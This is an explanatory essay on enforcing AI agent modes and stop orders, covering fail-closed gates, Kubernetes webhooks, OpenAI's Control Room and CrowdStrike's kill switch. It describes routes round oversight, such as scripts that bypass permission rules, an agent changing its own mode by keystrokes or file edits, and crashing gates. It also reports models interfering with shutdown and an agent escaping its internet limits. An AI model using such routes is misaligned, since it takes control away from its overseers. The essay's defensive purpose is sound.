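A harness can refuse the step. It has good information about what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, so it suits rules such as "deployments wait for a person". But it can't check what a permitted program does once it is running. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against reading a file applies to the built-in file tools and to commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Only the sandbox also blocks the script. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while the permission rules cover all tools, so a user needs both.

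Add-ons can also weaken a harness. In recent versions of Claude Code, an installed add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. But the refusal stands by default if the machine has administrator-managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Individual developers therefore have a weaker guarantee than before, when nothing could override a deny rule.

Kaptein and colleagues object more generally to checks that run inside the agent's own process. An agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them, and the company can't update or audit them independently. The objection is strongest when the agent can write to the harness's files or start programs outside its sandbox. A gateway on another machine is harder to tamper with, and the company can change its rules once for all 200 agents. It can also combine information about different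 agents. In the paper's example, a bank's advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they cross a barrier the bank must keep between the two departments.

The gateway gives no protection against calls that don't go through it. If the coding agent holds the deployment key and can reach the deployment server directly, a lockdown at the gateway won't stop it. The company can close this route by keeping the key in the gateway, or by giving the agent an account that cannot deploy. Restricted accounts are crude, because a database doesn't know why a program wants to delete a table. But if the account has no right to delete, the database refuses whether the request comes from the model, a script or an attacker's program. (A company that runs its own models can also stop them at the inference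 engine, the software that generates their output.)

For a simple mode, the check itself can be simple too. Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy as a function that takes the agent, its path so far, the proposed action and shared information about other agents, and returns the probability of a violation. Ordinary access control is the special case that looks only at the agent and the type of action. Adding the mode $m$ gives a check for an action $x$:

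$$\pi(m, x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in W(m) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A result of 1 means refusal. Lockdown needs little more than this, so the company can enforce much of it with accounts and network rules. Safe mode also needs some record of the agent's earlier actions, because the check has to know whether a person has approved this particular deployment. A rule against emailing customer data outside the company needs more of that record, since reading the data and sending an email may each be harmless on their own. Kaptein and colleagues are right that access control can't express that rule, but their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments on how well checks that use the record work.

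Each limit on the coding agent should be enforced as far from the model as that limit allows. During lockdown, the deployment account loses its rights, and the harness also refuses the call so that the agent gets a clear answer. In safe mode, the harness or gateway asks for approval. The prompt can still state the current mode so that the agent doesn't waste time on requests that will fail.

### Why a log can't replace a gate

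If the coding agent requests a command that deletes the customer table, a gate before dispatch can refuse the request. A monitor that reads the log can raise an alarm only after the table is gone, however fast the monitor runs. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat review after execution as a fallback for companies that can't intercept an agent's actions, for example because an outside service runs the agent and supplies only logs. Such a company can still limit the agent through the accounts it gives the service.

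Log review can prevent further harm if an alarm switches the agent to a stricter mode. An agent that copies customer records one at a time may get ten of them out before the monitor raises an alarm, and lockdown can then protect the rest. Log review can't prevent the harm from a single destructive command, because the alarm comes only after the command has run.

Some judgements also have to wait until the agent has acted. Koch would put a rule at the gate if harm must be prevented in advance, the necessary facts are available by then, and the rule is clear enough for a program to apply. The approval limit on purchases meets these conditions. Koch leaves the requirement to rank suppliers fairly to design, periodic audits and human review, because no single ranking shows whether the purchasing agent tends to favour someone. Claude Code combines advance checks with later review for sub-agents,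 which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, the sub-agent's actions as it works, and finally the sub-agent's full history. If the final review finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a warning to the result. The warning may stop the main agent from relying on bad work, but it can't undo a file deletion.

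### Protecting the mode setting

All of these checks depend on a stored value that records the current mode, and an agent that can change this value can lift its own restrictions. In tests, some models have interfered with mechanisms for shutting them down, so the value must be stored where the model cannot change it.

It is a mistake to store the mode in a project file that the agent may edit, because the agent could then change its own mode. Claude Code ignores `auto` and `bypassPermissions` as starting modes if they come from a project's own settings files. This also protects a developer who downloads someone else's project with a permissive setting inside. Claude could also, in principle, change its own mode by sending keystrokes if Claude Code runs in a terminal program that accepts them from other programs. The classifier blocks this by default, but it can make mistakes. Running the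 agent's commands where they can't reach that terminal would be more reliable.

A request to loosen an agent's mode needs proof of who sent it. It should also name the agent and the new mode, and include an expiry time and a number that the service accepts only once. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order to return to autonomous mode and send it again during the next lockdown. Requests to tighten the mode can have lighter checks, so that they still work in an emergency. One compromise is to let anyone at the machine stop a single agent, but require authentication for an order that stops every agent.

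Each transition also needs a log entry. For purchase approvals, Koch lists an approval token, the requester's identity, the time and a log that nobody can alter. The entry for a mode change should also record the old and new modes and when the harness applied the change. Before loosening restrictions, the service should write the entry, and it should refuse the change if the write fails. When tightening them, it should apply the change first, so that a full disk can't block a lockdown.

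The component that enforces the mode should write the log, because the agent's own reports may be wrong, as Lemkin found. The mode shown on a screen may also be wrong. If a developer switches a local Claude Code session to `bypassPermissions` from the terminal, the session doesn't send this change to Anthropic's web and phone apps, which keep showing the previous mode. Someone supervising the session by phone could think it still asks for approval.

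Sub-agents must inherit the restrictions of the agent that starts them. Otherwise, a coding agent in safe mode could start a sub-agent in autonomous mode and ask it to deploy. The sub-agent's sets $F$ and $W$ should remain subsets of the parent's, even when the parent's shrink. In auto mode, Claude Code checks a sub-agent's actions against the parent session's rules and ignores any permission mode in the sub-agent's definition. Lockdown should also block an agent from asking an independent, unrestricted agent to deploy, because the message itself has an outside effect.

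When settings conflict, an action should run only if all of them allow it. If one party puts the coding agent in "authoring" mode and another puts it in "release", the agent can neither edit nor deploy until the authority resolves the conflict. Claude Code's permission rules work similarly, in that a refusal in either the user's or the project's settings blocks an action that the other allows, apart from the exception for mods. OpenAI likewise gives the restriction precedence when a ChatGPT user holds two roles.

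A setting can't restrict an agent that never receives it. Anthropic lets administrators require Claude Code to fetch the organisation's current settings before it starts. If the fetch fails, Claude Code exits.

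## What should a gate do when a check fails or gives no answer?

When Claude Code exits because a fetch failed, nobody has found anything wrong with the session. A gate on a single action can run into the same problem when an agent asks to deploy and the check can't determine whether that's allowed. The designer has to decide in advance what the gate does in such cases. It should block a deployment but let through an order to lock the agent down.

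### Pass, fail and unknown

A gate's result is pass, fail or unknown, where unknown means the check gave no usable answer. Zabolotnii (2026) writes these results as 1, 0 and ⊥ in *Trust Is Not a Score*. When a gate controls an action, failing closed means refusing the action if the result is unknown as well as if it is a fail.

Many gates have only two results, so the programmer has to decide which one a crash counts as. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that are short programs with no language model. Each one takes the tool's name, the details of the call and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". If a gate crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call through, so that faulty gates don't block legitimate calls. That is a reasonable choice for a study that measures how often agents complete their tasks, but in a live system, anyone who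 finds an input that crashes the gate could use it to bypass the check.

Even when "fail" and "unknown" both lead to refusal, the gate should report them separately, because the agent should respond to them differently. The coding agent should stop asking for a deployment that the policy service has refused, but it can ask again in a minute if the service was restarting. OpenAI's Codex already distinguishes its reviewer's timeouts from denials.

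### Where unknown results come from

The simplest reason a check gives no answer is a timeout. The harness has to limit how long it waits for a reply and discard any that arrives later. Otherwise a late "allow" could release a deployment after the agent has moved on to another plan.

A checker can also crash. Claude Code lets users add their own checks, called hooks, which can run before a tool call. A hook returns a number, called an exit code, when it finishes. In mid-2025, Anthropic documented that exit code 2 blocked the call. After any other error code, Claude Code showed the error to the user and carried on. A Python script that crashes normally returns 1, so a typo in a security hook could disable it. Newer versions have an `onFailure` setting that can make a failed hook block the action. The default for most events is still to proceed, so hooks can fail open even though the classifier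 in the same product fails closed.

Sometimes the checker works but can't read its policy. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, has an experimental feature that loads policies from files. If a file is invalid at startup, the API server, which receives requests to change the cluster, won't start (Kubernetes, 2026). If an engineer introduces an error while the server is running, the server logs the error and keeps the last valid version. This is sensible for routine edits but dangerous if a company orders a lockdown by publishing a stricter policy, because a typo in the new file would leave the permissive policy in force. It would be safer to write and test the lockdown policy beforehand, so that the company only has to select it when ordering a lockdown.

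Evidence can be too old to answer the question. In one of Zabolotnii's examples, an agent is preparing a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a test report on yesterday's version of the code. Each kind of evidence therefore needs a maximum age, or a link to the exact version it describes. (An approval can also go stale between the reviewer's decision and dispatch, which matters most when a lockdown begins in between.)

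A gap in the approval log has a similar effect, because the gate can't verify whether a person approved the deployment. Zabolotnii treats a missing record as an operational failure, not as paperwork to complete later.

Finally, the approver may not respond, for example because the engineer is asleep. Under Zabolotnii's rule, a required review that misses its deadline leads to a delay or a stop, never to automatic approval. The policy must also name a qualified reviewer and limit the queue, because a reviewer with 300 requests waiting is unlikely to answer in time. OpenAI's Control Room has a 30-minute rule for unanswered alerts, but that rule concerns the delivery of stop orders.

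A check that never runs is harder to notice than any of these, since it produces no error. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives an example in which programs could once create deployments through more than one version of the Kubernetes interface. Release 1.16 removed an old interface version, so a check registered only for that one no longer runs on any deployments. As a precaution, Zabolotnii lets a gate count as "not applicable" only if the current policy records what the gate covers and why it doesn't apply.

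### Every applicable gate must pass

Let $\mathcal{G}_t$ be the set of gates that apply to an action at time $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the next step that the policy selects. Leaving out the inputs to each gate, Zabolotnii's rule is

$$\text{Permit} = [\delta_t = \text{act}] \wedge \bigwedge_{g \in \mathcal{G}_t} [g = 1]$$

Each square bracket is true or false, and $\wedge$ means "and". The action runs only if the policy has selected "act" and every applicable gate returns 1. A single 0 or ⊥ blocks it. If a bug makes the policy select "act" too early, the gates can still block the action.

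A refused agent still needs something to do next. Zabolotnii lists six basic gates, with the steps that may follow when one of them doesn't pass:

| Gate | Passes when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The policy allows the action, or a required review has approved it | Escalate, defer or stop |
| Context | The required information is fresh and traceable | Retry, defer or stop |
| Evidence | The record is complete and its sources are valid | Verify, retry or stop |
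| Eligibility | The component may do this task, in this version and field | Switch to another component, or stop |
| Supervision | A suitable reviewer is available within the limits on workload, queue and time | Defer or stop |
| Resolution | No earlier failure on the way to this action remains unresolved | Retry, escalate or stop |

Deferring an action means holding it in a safe state, while stopping it means abandoning it. Suppose the coding agent tries to deploy with yesterday's test report. The context gate fails, so the agent runs the tests again. They pass, but the release needs a person's approval and no engineer is on duty until morning, so the supervision gate fails and the deployment is deferred.

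Each proposed action has a retry budget. Retrying or switching to another component uses up some of it, and once it is gone, the agent can only escalate, defer or stop. Without this limit, an agent could repeat a request until an unreliable check happened to pass it. If the agent escalates to a person, the failure stands until that person resolves the problem or formally takes responsibility for the action, and the log has to record who did so and why.

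### Why a risk score can let a failure through

An alternative is to add the results into a risk score. Let $m_i$ be 1 if check $i$ finds a problem and 0 if it doesn't, and give each check a weight $w_i$. The system refuses the action once $\sum_i w_i m_i$ reaches a limit $\tau$. Suppose the coding agent's deployments go through three checks, for exposed customer data (weight 0.5), failed tests (0.3) and a missing rollback plan (0.2), with a limit of 0.5:

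| Problem found | Score | Score rule | All-gates rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | allows | allows |
| No rollback plan | 0.2 | allows | refuses |
| Failed tests | 0.3 | allows | refuses |
| Exposed customer data | 0.5 | refuses | refuses |
| Failed tests and no rollback plan | 0.5 | refuses | refuses |

The company may accept this if failed tests are only a warning. But if passing the tests is required for deployment, the score rule doesn't enforce that requirement, because good results on the other two checks make up for the failure.

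Zabolotnii proves that the two rules make the same decision in every case if and only if the limit is no higher than the smallest weight ($\tau \le \min_i w_i$). The proof assumes that all weights and the limit are positive, that each check gives a yes or a no, and that each check can be the only one to find a problem. When the condition holds, any single problem reaches the limit. If the limit is higher than some check's weight, a problem found by that check alone gets through. In the example, the limit would have to be 0.2 or lower, and then the weights would no longer affect any decision.

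The score rule also handles unknown results badly. The sum needs a number for a crashed check, and if the programmer leaves the value at 0, the crash counts as a pass. With these weights and this limit, the test check cannot fail closed on its own, because even if the programmer enters 1 for its crash, the score is only 0.3 and the deployment goes ahead.

Zabolotnii found the additive pattern in one vendor's documentation. In the documentation's introductory example, the software quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores 0.38 if nothing else looks wrong, which is too low for either quarantine or human review. Another guide from the same vendor avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for each hazard.

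Some risks come in degrees, and a yes-or-no answer loses that information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, rates an action on the confidentiality of its data, how hard it is to reverse and how far damage could spread. It uses the highest of the three ratings instead of their sum, so a low rating can't offset a high one. This method can also fail closed if a missing rating counts as the highest possible. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the all-gates rule leaves to the design of each gate. Scores of either kind can also help prioritize requests for review.

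### What the tests add to the proof

Zabolotnii compared the rules on file changes proposed by a coding agent. The study first reported 280 cases, but most were near copies of one another, and a correction in October 2026 replaced them with 174 distinct ones. Half contained a planted fault, such as a password hidden in encoded text or a file path that led outside the permitted folder. With the vendor's example weights and limit, the score rule allowed 80 of the 87 faulty changes. The all-gates rule allowed seven at first, and none after Zabolotnii improved the checks in response. It refused two of the 87 harmless changes.

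Most of this apparently large advantage comes from the vendor's settings. With a limit of 0.05, the score rule made the same decision as the all-gates rule in every case. Letting no faults through is also a weak result when the designer has adjusted the checks on the same cases.

A fairer test used 124 cases that Codex wrote without seeing the checks. The all-gates rule allowed 35 of 79 faults. Some of these were obviously fake passwords or faults the checks were never meant to find. After reviewing them, Zabolotnii counted 16 real misses out of 62, or 26%. The best version of the score rule missed the same ones, because both rules relied on the same checks. So once a score rule has a low enough limit, a company gains more from improving its checks than from changing how it combines them.

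All of these faults were bad file changes rather than crashed or slow checkers, so the results don't measure how well the rule handles unknown results. A smaller test by Zabolotnii comes closer, using 18 sequences of events, some with outdated approvals or unavailable reviewers. The full system produced the expected outcome in all 18, compared with 12 for a version that looked only at the current gate results and 16 for a version that assumed a reviewer was always available. Zabolotnii wrote both the rules and the expected outcomes, so the test checks whether the system follows its specification, not whether it would work in a real company.

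### Unknown results and the direction of a mode change

For mode changes, the all-gates rule suits only loosening, because an unknown result must not block tightening. If it did, an attacker could keep a compromised agent running just by taking the verification service offline. The harness should therefore treat an order like this:

| Result of checking the order | Tighten | Loosen |
|---|---|---|
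| Pass | apply | apply |
| Unknown | apply, and keep trying to verify | refuse |
| Fail | refuse and raise an alarm | refuse |

For tightening, "unknown" and "fail" lead to opposite outcomes, so a gate that reports both as "no" can't implement this table. If an order to lock down all 200 agents has no signature or an invalid one, the check has failed, and the harness can refuse the order. If the order has a signature but the service that verifies signatures is down, the result is unknown, and the harness should lock down. An attacker who can disable the service could then stop the company's work with forged orders. The company can make this much harder by storing the verification key on each machine, so that the harness can check signatures without the network.

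One rule covers changes in either direction. If the result of checking a change from $m$ to $m'$ is unknown, the harness should allow only what both modes allow:

$$F = F(m) \cap F(m'), \qquad W = W(m) \cap W(m')$$

If the result of a mode change is unknown, the agent should keep only the actions that both the old and new modes allow. When the change only removes permissions, this leaves the agent with the new mode's permissions, and when it only adds them, with the old mode's. In a move from "authoring" to "release", the agent loses the power to edit and doesn't gain the power to deploy, which will annoy the developer but fails closed. If the harness can't read the current mode at all, the agent keeps only the actions that every mode allows, which in the three-mode scheme means lockdown.

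### Kubernetes makes the choice explicit

Kubernetes lets users choose whether a change goes ahead when a check gives no answer. Before the API server saves a change, it can send the request to an admission webhook, a separate web service that determines whether to allow it. If the call fails or times out, the API server follows the webhook's `failurePolicy` setting. With `Fail`, the default, it rejects the change. With `Ignore`, it continues without the webhook's response. Under either policy, a working webhook can still reject a change. The API server waits ten seconds for a response by default, and users can set the limit from one to 30 seconds.

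Kubernetes also counts the two kinds of rejection separately, so an engineer can see whether a sudden rise comes from bad requests or a broken webhook.

Software makers can override the default. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program are running, sets its webhooks to `Ignore`. Users who want validation every time have to change the setting to `Fail`, according to *Admission Webhooks* in KEDA's version 2.14 documentation. A company can therefore have a fail-open gate that nobody there chose.

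Failing open is sometimes the better design. Some webhooks change requests, for example by filling in missing settings, and others only accept or reject them. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends `Ignore` for the first kind, which lets requests continue if the webhook fails, followed by a validating check on the final result. Requests that already comply still go through, and the validator rejects the rest. Similarly, an agent's harness could let a tool that removes passwords from outgoing messages fail open, as long as a later gate refuses any message that still contains one and that gate fails closed.

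The setting can also vary by type of request. One example in the documentation sends most changes to a webhook with `Ignore`, and changes to access rights to a second webhook with `Fail`. A single service can handle requests for both webhooks. The conditions that select a webhook can compare the old and new versions of an object. If a company stored its agents' modes in Kubernetes, it could use such conditions to apply `Fail` to requests that loosen a mode and `Ignore` to requests that tighten one.

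### When a gate blocks its own repair

A fail-closed webhook can block the change that would fix it. Suppose the service behind the webhook runs in the same cluster and its machine breaks down. Kubernetes tries to start a new copy elsewhere, which counts as a change, so the API server must get the webhook's approval. The webhook is down, so the API server rejects the change. Kubernetes' guidance also warns that if two webhooks check each other and both go down together, neither can start again.

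Venafi published an account by Jetstack engineers of an outage in a development cluster that many teams shared. A webhook the engineers had added to enforce company policy stopped responding. During an upgrade, a new API server tried to update one of its own settings while starting. The update waited for the webhook and timed out, so the server failed its health check and kept restarting. Machines in the cluster then couldn't report that they were healthy, and an automatic repair system began destroying and recreating all of them in an endless loop. Every team lost service. The webhook had blocked a system that it needed in order to run. The account doesn't say whether the webhook used `Fail`, and a long wait might have caused the same timeout under `Ignore`.

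The engineers ended the outage by deleting the webhook's configuration. Kubernetes never sends changes to webhook configurations through webhooks, so a failing webhook can't block this fix. Afterwards they limited the webhook to the teams' own areas and to the two types of object their policy covered. They also added a health check that restarts the policy service when it stops responding.

Anyone with enough privileges to delete a faulty policy can also delete one that is working correctly. The experimental policy files are meant to prevent this. A policy in a file can forbid the deletion of other policies, and Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* notes that nobody can view or change the file-based policies through the API. If such a policy blocks too much, an engineer can repair it without relying on the gate by editing the file on the server's disk.

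Another approach is to exempt essential operations from checks. AWS's *Admission Webhook Protection* describes an option that lets core networking and certain system operations bypass customers' webhooks. The exemptions depend on the type of object, its name and location, and who makes the request. AWS recommends the option for all production clusters but leaves it off by default. Kubernetes' documentation also gives an example of a "breakglass" permission that lets particular users skip one webhook.

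Each exemption is a way around the gate, so the one for repairs must be available only to people. If the policy service crashes and the company normally deploys through its coding agent, the gate will block the fix. An engineer then needs a way to deploy it without the agent or the policy service, using a key that the agent can't read.

### What five checks cost

Suppose a deployment has to pass five gates, and each is available 99.9% of the time. One such gate is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the gates fail independently, the chance that all five are available at a given moment is

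$$0.999^5 \approx 0.995$$

At least one gate is therefore down about 0.5% of the time, so the agent can't deploy for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. With ten gates, that rises to about 7.2 hours. Keeping the total at 43 minutes with five gates would mean limiting each gate's downtime to about nine minutes a month.

Independent outages cause close to the most total downtime possible, because they rarely overlap. If all five gates ran on one server and failed only when it did, the total would be 43 minutes. But a shared server would give an attacker a single target.

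Spare copies reduce refusals caused by outages without weakening the fail-closed rule. If each gate has two copies, either of which can answer, and each is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, both are down one millionth of the time. The five pairs would then cause about 13 seconds of refusals a month. The real figure would be higher because copies share software and policies, so a malformed policy can disable both at once.

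The harness can also refuse only the actions that need the broken gate. If only the test check is down, the coding agent can still read and edit files. *Governed MCP* requires a score for every tool call, so it denies all calls while its scoring model is unavailable. Short timeouts keep agents from waiting on a checker that is down, but they also cause slow answers to be treated as unknown, so a timeout that is too short causes refusals even when nothing is broken.

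## How does a stop order reach agents that are already running?

In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged one of the company's training runs. A person was looking at the alert within minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had published a procedure for this situation a month earlier.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure for pausing a run. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (word or piece of a word) it produces and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false,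 and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports the same two deadlines. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

As written, this rule fails closed, because an unknown result leads to a pause. But people must carry it out, and the published procedure has no mechanism that stops the run at minute 30 if they do nothing.

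In the September run, an agent got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The alert came about 12 minutes later, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes after that, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, and OpenAI, quoted by NDTV, said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone eventually ended the run by hand. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the run continued for about two hours past the deadline.

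The reviewers may have assumed that the run could continue because it had not stopped automatically. If so, an unreliable automatic stop was worse than none, since without one they would have known that they had to decide. A timer that ended the run at minute 30 unless a reviewer had cleared the alert would be safer, because the run would then stop if the staff were confused.

### Control Room, step by step

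On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that tracks the work models do across the company's research infrastructure and can stop any of it. The 30-minute rule sets when people should stop a run, and Control Room carries out the stop order.

The service deals with jobs and inference engines, the software that generates a model's output. A job is a piece of research, such as running a training experiment, testing a model or processing a large data set. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Switching off an engine would interrupt other people's work and might leave the suspect job running on other engines, so a stop order has to name the job.

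The process works like this:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives a unique ID.
2. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with its ID to an engine.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and generates output only if it may.
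5. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitor sends its ID to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. Engines then refuse all its new requests, whichever model it asks for.

In OpenAI's training runs on its most advanced models, another model monitors everything the model being trained does. If a problem is serious enough, the monitoring system can send the stop order itself. An automatic stop could have prevented the confusion in September, but only if the system had rated the alert that serious. CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that Control Room alone would have prevented its earlier incidents.

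The safety case comes much earlier than the stop order. It lets people refuse risky work before any model runs, but it can't take account of what the agent later does. Diario TI and CIOL both report the requirement, but neither reports whether Control Room withholds an ID from a job that has no approved case. Withholding the ID would enforce the requirement, but if researchers only have to fill in a form, someone in a hurry may skip it.

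Control Room is also less precise than the operating modes described earlier. It controls only whether a job gets any output, so it can't put an agent in a safe mode that allows reading and blocks deployments. That would require checking each tool call, and an engine receives only requests for text.

### Why the check is in the inference engine

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI considers research teams' own code unsuitable for critical protections. Researchers change that code often, and many separate teams write and run it. If each team added its own stop command, a bug in one experiment could disable that experiment's command without anyone noticing until they needed it.

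However, all research jobs need output from a model, and OpenAI's research uses only a few versions of the software that produces it. A small group of engineers can maintain a check in that software and apply it to every job, so the stop works even if a job's own code is completely broken. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendation of complete mediation, because an agent can't keep using OpenAI's models without passing the check.

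Many other systems rely on the running program to check for a stop order. Galtea's *Cancel a job*, from the documentation of a service for testing AI products, describes one such system. Cancelling a queued job removes it from the queue. Cancelling a running job sends a signal, and the worker program stops sending out further work once it detects the signal at its next checkpoint. Suppose the coding agent's harness used this method and checked for signals only between tool calls. If the agent had just started a 20-minute build, the harness wouldn't detect a stop order until the build finished. If the harness had frozen, it would never detect the order.

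Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing AI models, also sends its commands to the running process. According to UK AISI's *Control Channel*, an operator can cancel a task, drain it so that samples already under way finish and no new ones start, or pause it and optionally hold the samples in progress as well. These options are gentler than cutting off the model and suit a long test that has merely stalled. If an agent might be working against its operators, a stop that doesn't need the agent's own process to respond is much safer.

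The company with 200 coding agents probably rents its models from a vendor and can't modify the inference engines. It can get a similar effect by sending every model request through its own gateway, which holds the access key for the vendor's API and refuses requests from any agent named in a stop order.

### When Control Room is down

If Control Room stops working, the engines refuse all requests for model output until it is back. Diario TI reports that they also refuse requests if anyone disables the service, including an attacker who tampers with it. Such an attacker can't keep a dangerous job running but can halt OpenAI's research, so the service needs strong protection and spare capacity.

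At the time of the announcement, this fail-closed behaviour was active for all research jobs using OpenAI's most advanced models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days. In early November, therefore, Control Room could deliver a stop order to some jobs that might have kept running if Control Room itself failed.

As with *Governed MCP*, failing closed does not protect against wrong answers. An attacker who alters Control Room's records could restart a terminated job, so protecting the records is as important as keeping the service available.

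A crashed monitor is harder to deal with because it sends no alerts, so Control Room can't distinguish it from a monitor that has found nothing wrong. A designer can solve this by requiring the monitor to confirm every minute or so that it is working, and suspending the job if the confirmations stop. The accounts of Control Room cover the loss of the central service but not of a monitor.

OpenAI also has to find engines that run without the permission check. A researcher might start one from an old copy of the software that lacks the check, or turn the check off while debugging and forget to restore it. Someone might also bypass the check deliberately. Such an engine would keep serving a terminated job, even with Control Room down, because it doesn't need Control Room's approval. OpenAI searches continuously for these engines, using both agents and ordinary programs.

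Sweeps find an engine only after someone has started it, so an unregistered engine can run for a time before it is discovered. A stronger design would prevent unregistered engines from loading the model, for example by encrypting the model and giving the key only to registered engines. Sweeps would still be useful for testing whether that protection worked. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent security assessment showing that it has closed every way around the check.

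### Where the 35 seconds come from

According to OpenAI, a job can continue to make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. OpenAI attributes this revocation delay to caching. After an engine receives authorisation for a job to continue, it can reuse that authorisation for a while. If the stop order arrives just after the engine has stored a new authorisation, the job can keep getting output until that authorisation expires.

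Caching exists because of the volume of requests. Suppose there are $N$ pairs of a job and an engine serving it, and each pair handles $r$ requests per second. Without a cache, Control Room must answer $Nr$ checks per second. If engines keep each authorisation for $T$ seconds, each pair needs at most one check every $T$ seconds, so the load is at most $N/T$. The price is a delay of up to $T$. With invented figures of 10,000 pairs and 50 requests per second for each, the trade looks like this:

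| Cache lifetime | Checks per second, at most | Longest delay from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 500,000 | none |
| 1 second | 10,000 | 1 second |
| 5 seconds | 2,000 | 5 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 333 | 30 seconds |

Even a one-second cache removes 98% of the checks in this example. Below one second, each halving of the delay doubles the load. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero, but most of the improvement may be possible at a manageable load long before then.

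The maximum matters more than the average here, because a job may use many engines and doesn't stop until the last one refuses it. If each engine's authorisation has a random amount of time left when the order arrives, and the job uses $k$ engines, the expected wait for the last one is

$$T \cdot \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With a 30-second cache, that is 15 seconds for one engine but 27 seconds for nine.

Control Room could also send each stop order straight to the engines, telling them to delete the stored authorisation. Most stops would then take effect almost immediately. But a message can get lost, and an engine that misses it will carry on until the authorisation expires, so the expiry time still sets the maximum delay. If the system relied only on messages and permissions never expired, it would fail open whenever the network between Control Room and an engine broke down.

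If an engine checked a job's authorisation only at the start of each request, a long response that began just before the authorisation expired could continue for minutes. OpenAI claims that model output halts within 35 seconds, so either its engines also interrupt responses in progress or it limits their length in some other way. The press accounts describe only the refusal of new requests.

All these figures come from OpenAI. Diario TI notes that nobody has independently validated the 35-second figure or how the system works. According to CIOL, OpenAI also hasn't published independent test results under different operating conditions, the number of jobs it has stopped with Control Room, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Heavy traffic or a partial network failure could lengthen the delay, so an outside tester would most want to run stop drills under those conditions.

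### What the 35 seconds leave out

The clock starts when Control Room receives the order. The time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do comes before that, and it can be much longer:

| Stage | OpenAI's limit or target | The September run |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes after the system picks up the activity | About 12 minutes after the agent's request |
| Review and decision | 30 minutes, for the most serious alerts | About 2.5 hours, including the manual stop |
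| Order takes effect | 35 seconds, as announced in November | Included in the row above |

The September incident lasted about 162 minutes, from the agent's request to the end of the run. The 35-second revocation delay was less than 0.4% of that. Eliminating it would have made almost no difference, whereas issuing the stop order automatically at the time of the alert would have saved about two and a half hours. The total time in which an agent can do damage also includes the time taken to detect the problem and to decide to stop the agent.

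The last 35 seconds matter more when the order is automatic. If a monitor detects a problem within a second and sends the order immediately, caching becomes the largest part of the delay. An agent that makes one tool call every three seconds could make 11 more calls in those 35 seconds, which may be too many if it is deleting files.

If the monitor misses the problem, it sends no order and the 35 seconds never begin.

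Control Room also can't stop programs that don't need a model. CIOL explains that the research process may keep running after Control Room withdraws its authorisation, although it can't get more output from the controlled engines. Suppose the coding agent has written and started a script that copies customer records to another server one at a time. Control Room can stop the agent from writing a second script, but the first doesn't need a model, so it will run until it finishes or something else stops it. Cutting off the model therefore isn't enough to put an agent in lockdown, because a running program can still start new actions with outside effects.

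A program could also ask another company's model for help if it could reach one over the internet. The September agent had contacted an outside chatbot. Control Room governs only OpenAI's engines, so a job's network restrictions have to keep it away from other models. OpenAI tightened those restrictions after the incident. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the models had no internet connection when training resumed on 1 October.

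Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. Raj reports that the systems serving OpenAI's customers are more centralised and already have ways to take a model out of service, but Diario TI found no figures for how long that takes. Withdrawing a model would affect everyone who uses it, so it is a poor way to stop one customer's agent. The company with 200 coding agents needs its own stop mechanism, whichever vendor supplies the model.

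### Stopping the agent where it runs

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, announced AI Kill Switch in November 2026. It lets a security team terminate an agent on the machine where it is running, prevent it from restarting, and cut off its access to the organisation's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. It is part of Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's platform for monitoring an organisation's agents.

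The two systems have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Control Room | AI Kill Switch |
|---|---|---|
| What the order names | A research job | An agent |
| What it cuts off | Output from OpenAI's models | The running agent, its restarts and its network access |
| What may continue | Programs the agent has already started | Not specified in Cybernews's account |
| Time to take effect | 35 seconds at most, according to OpenAI | No figure reported |

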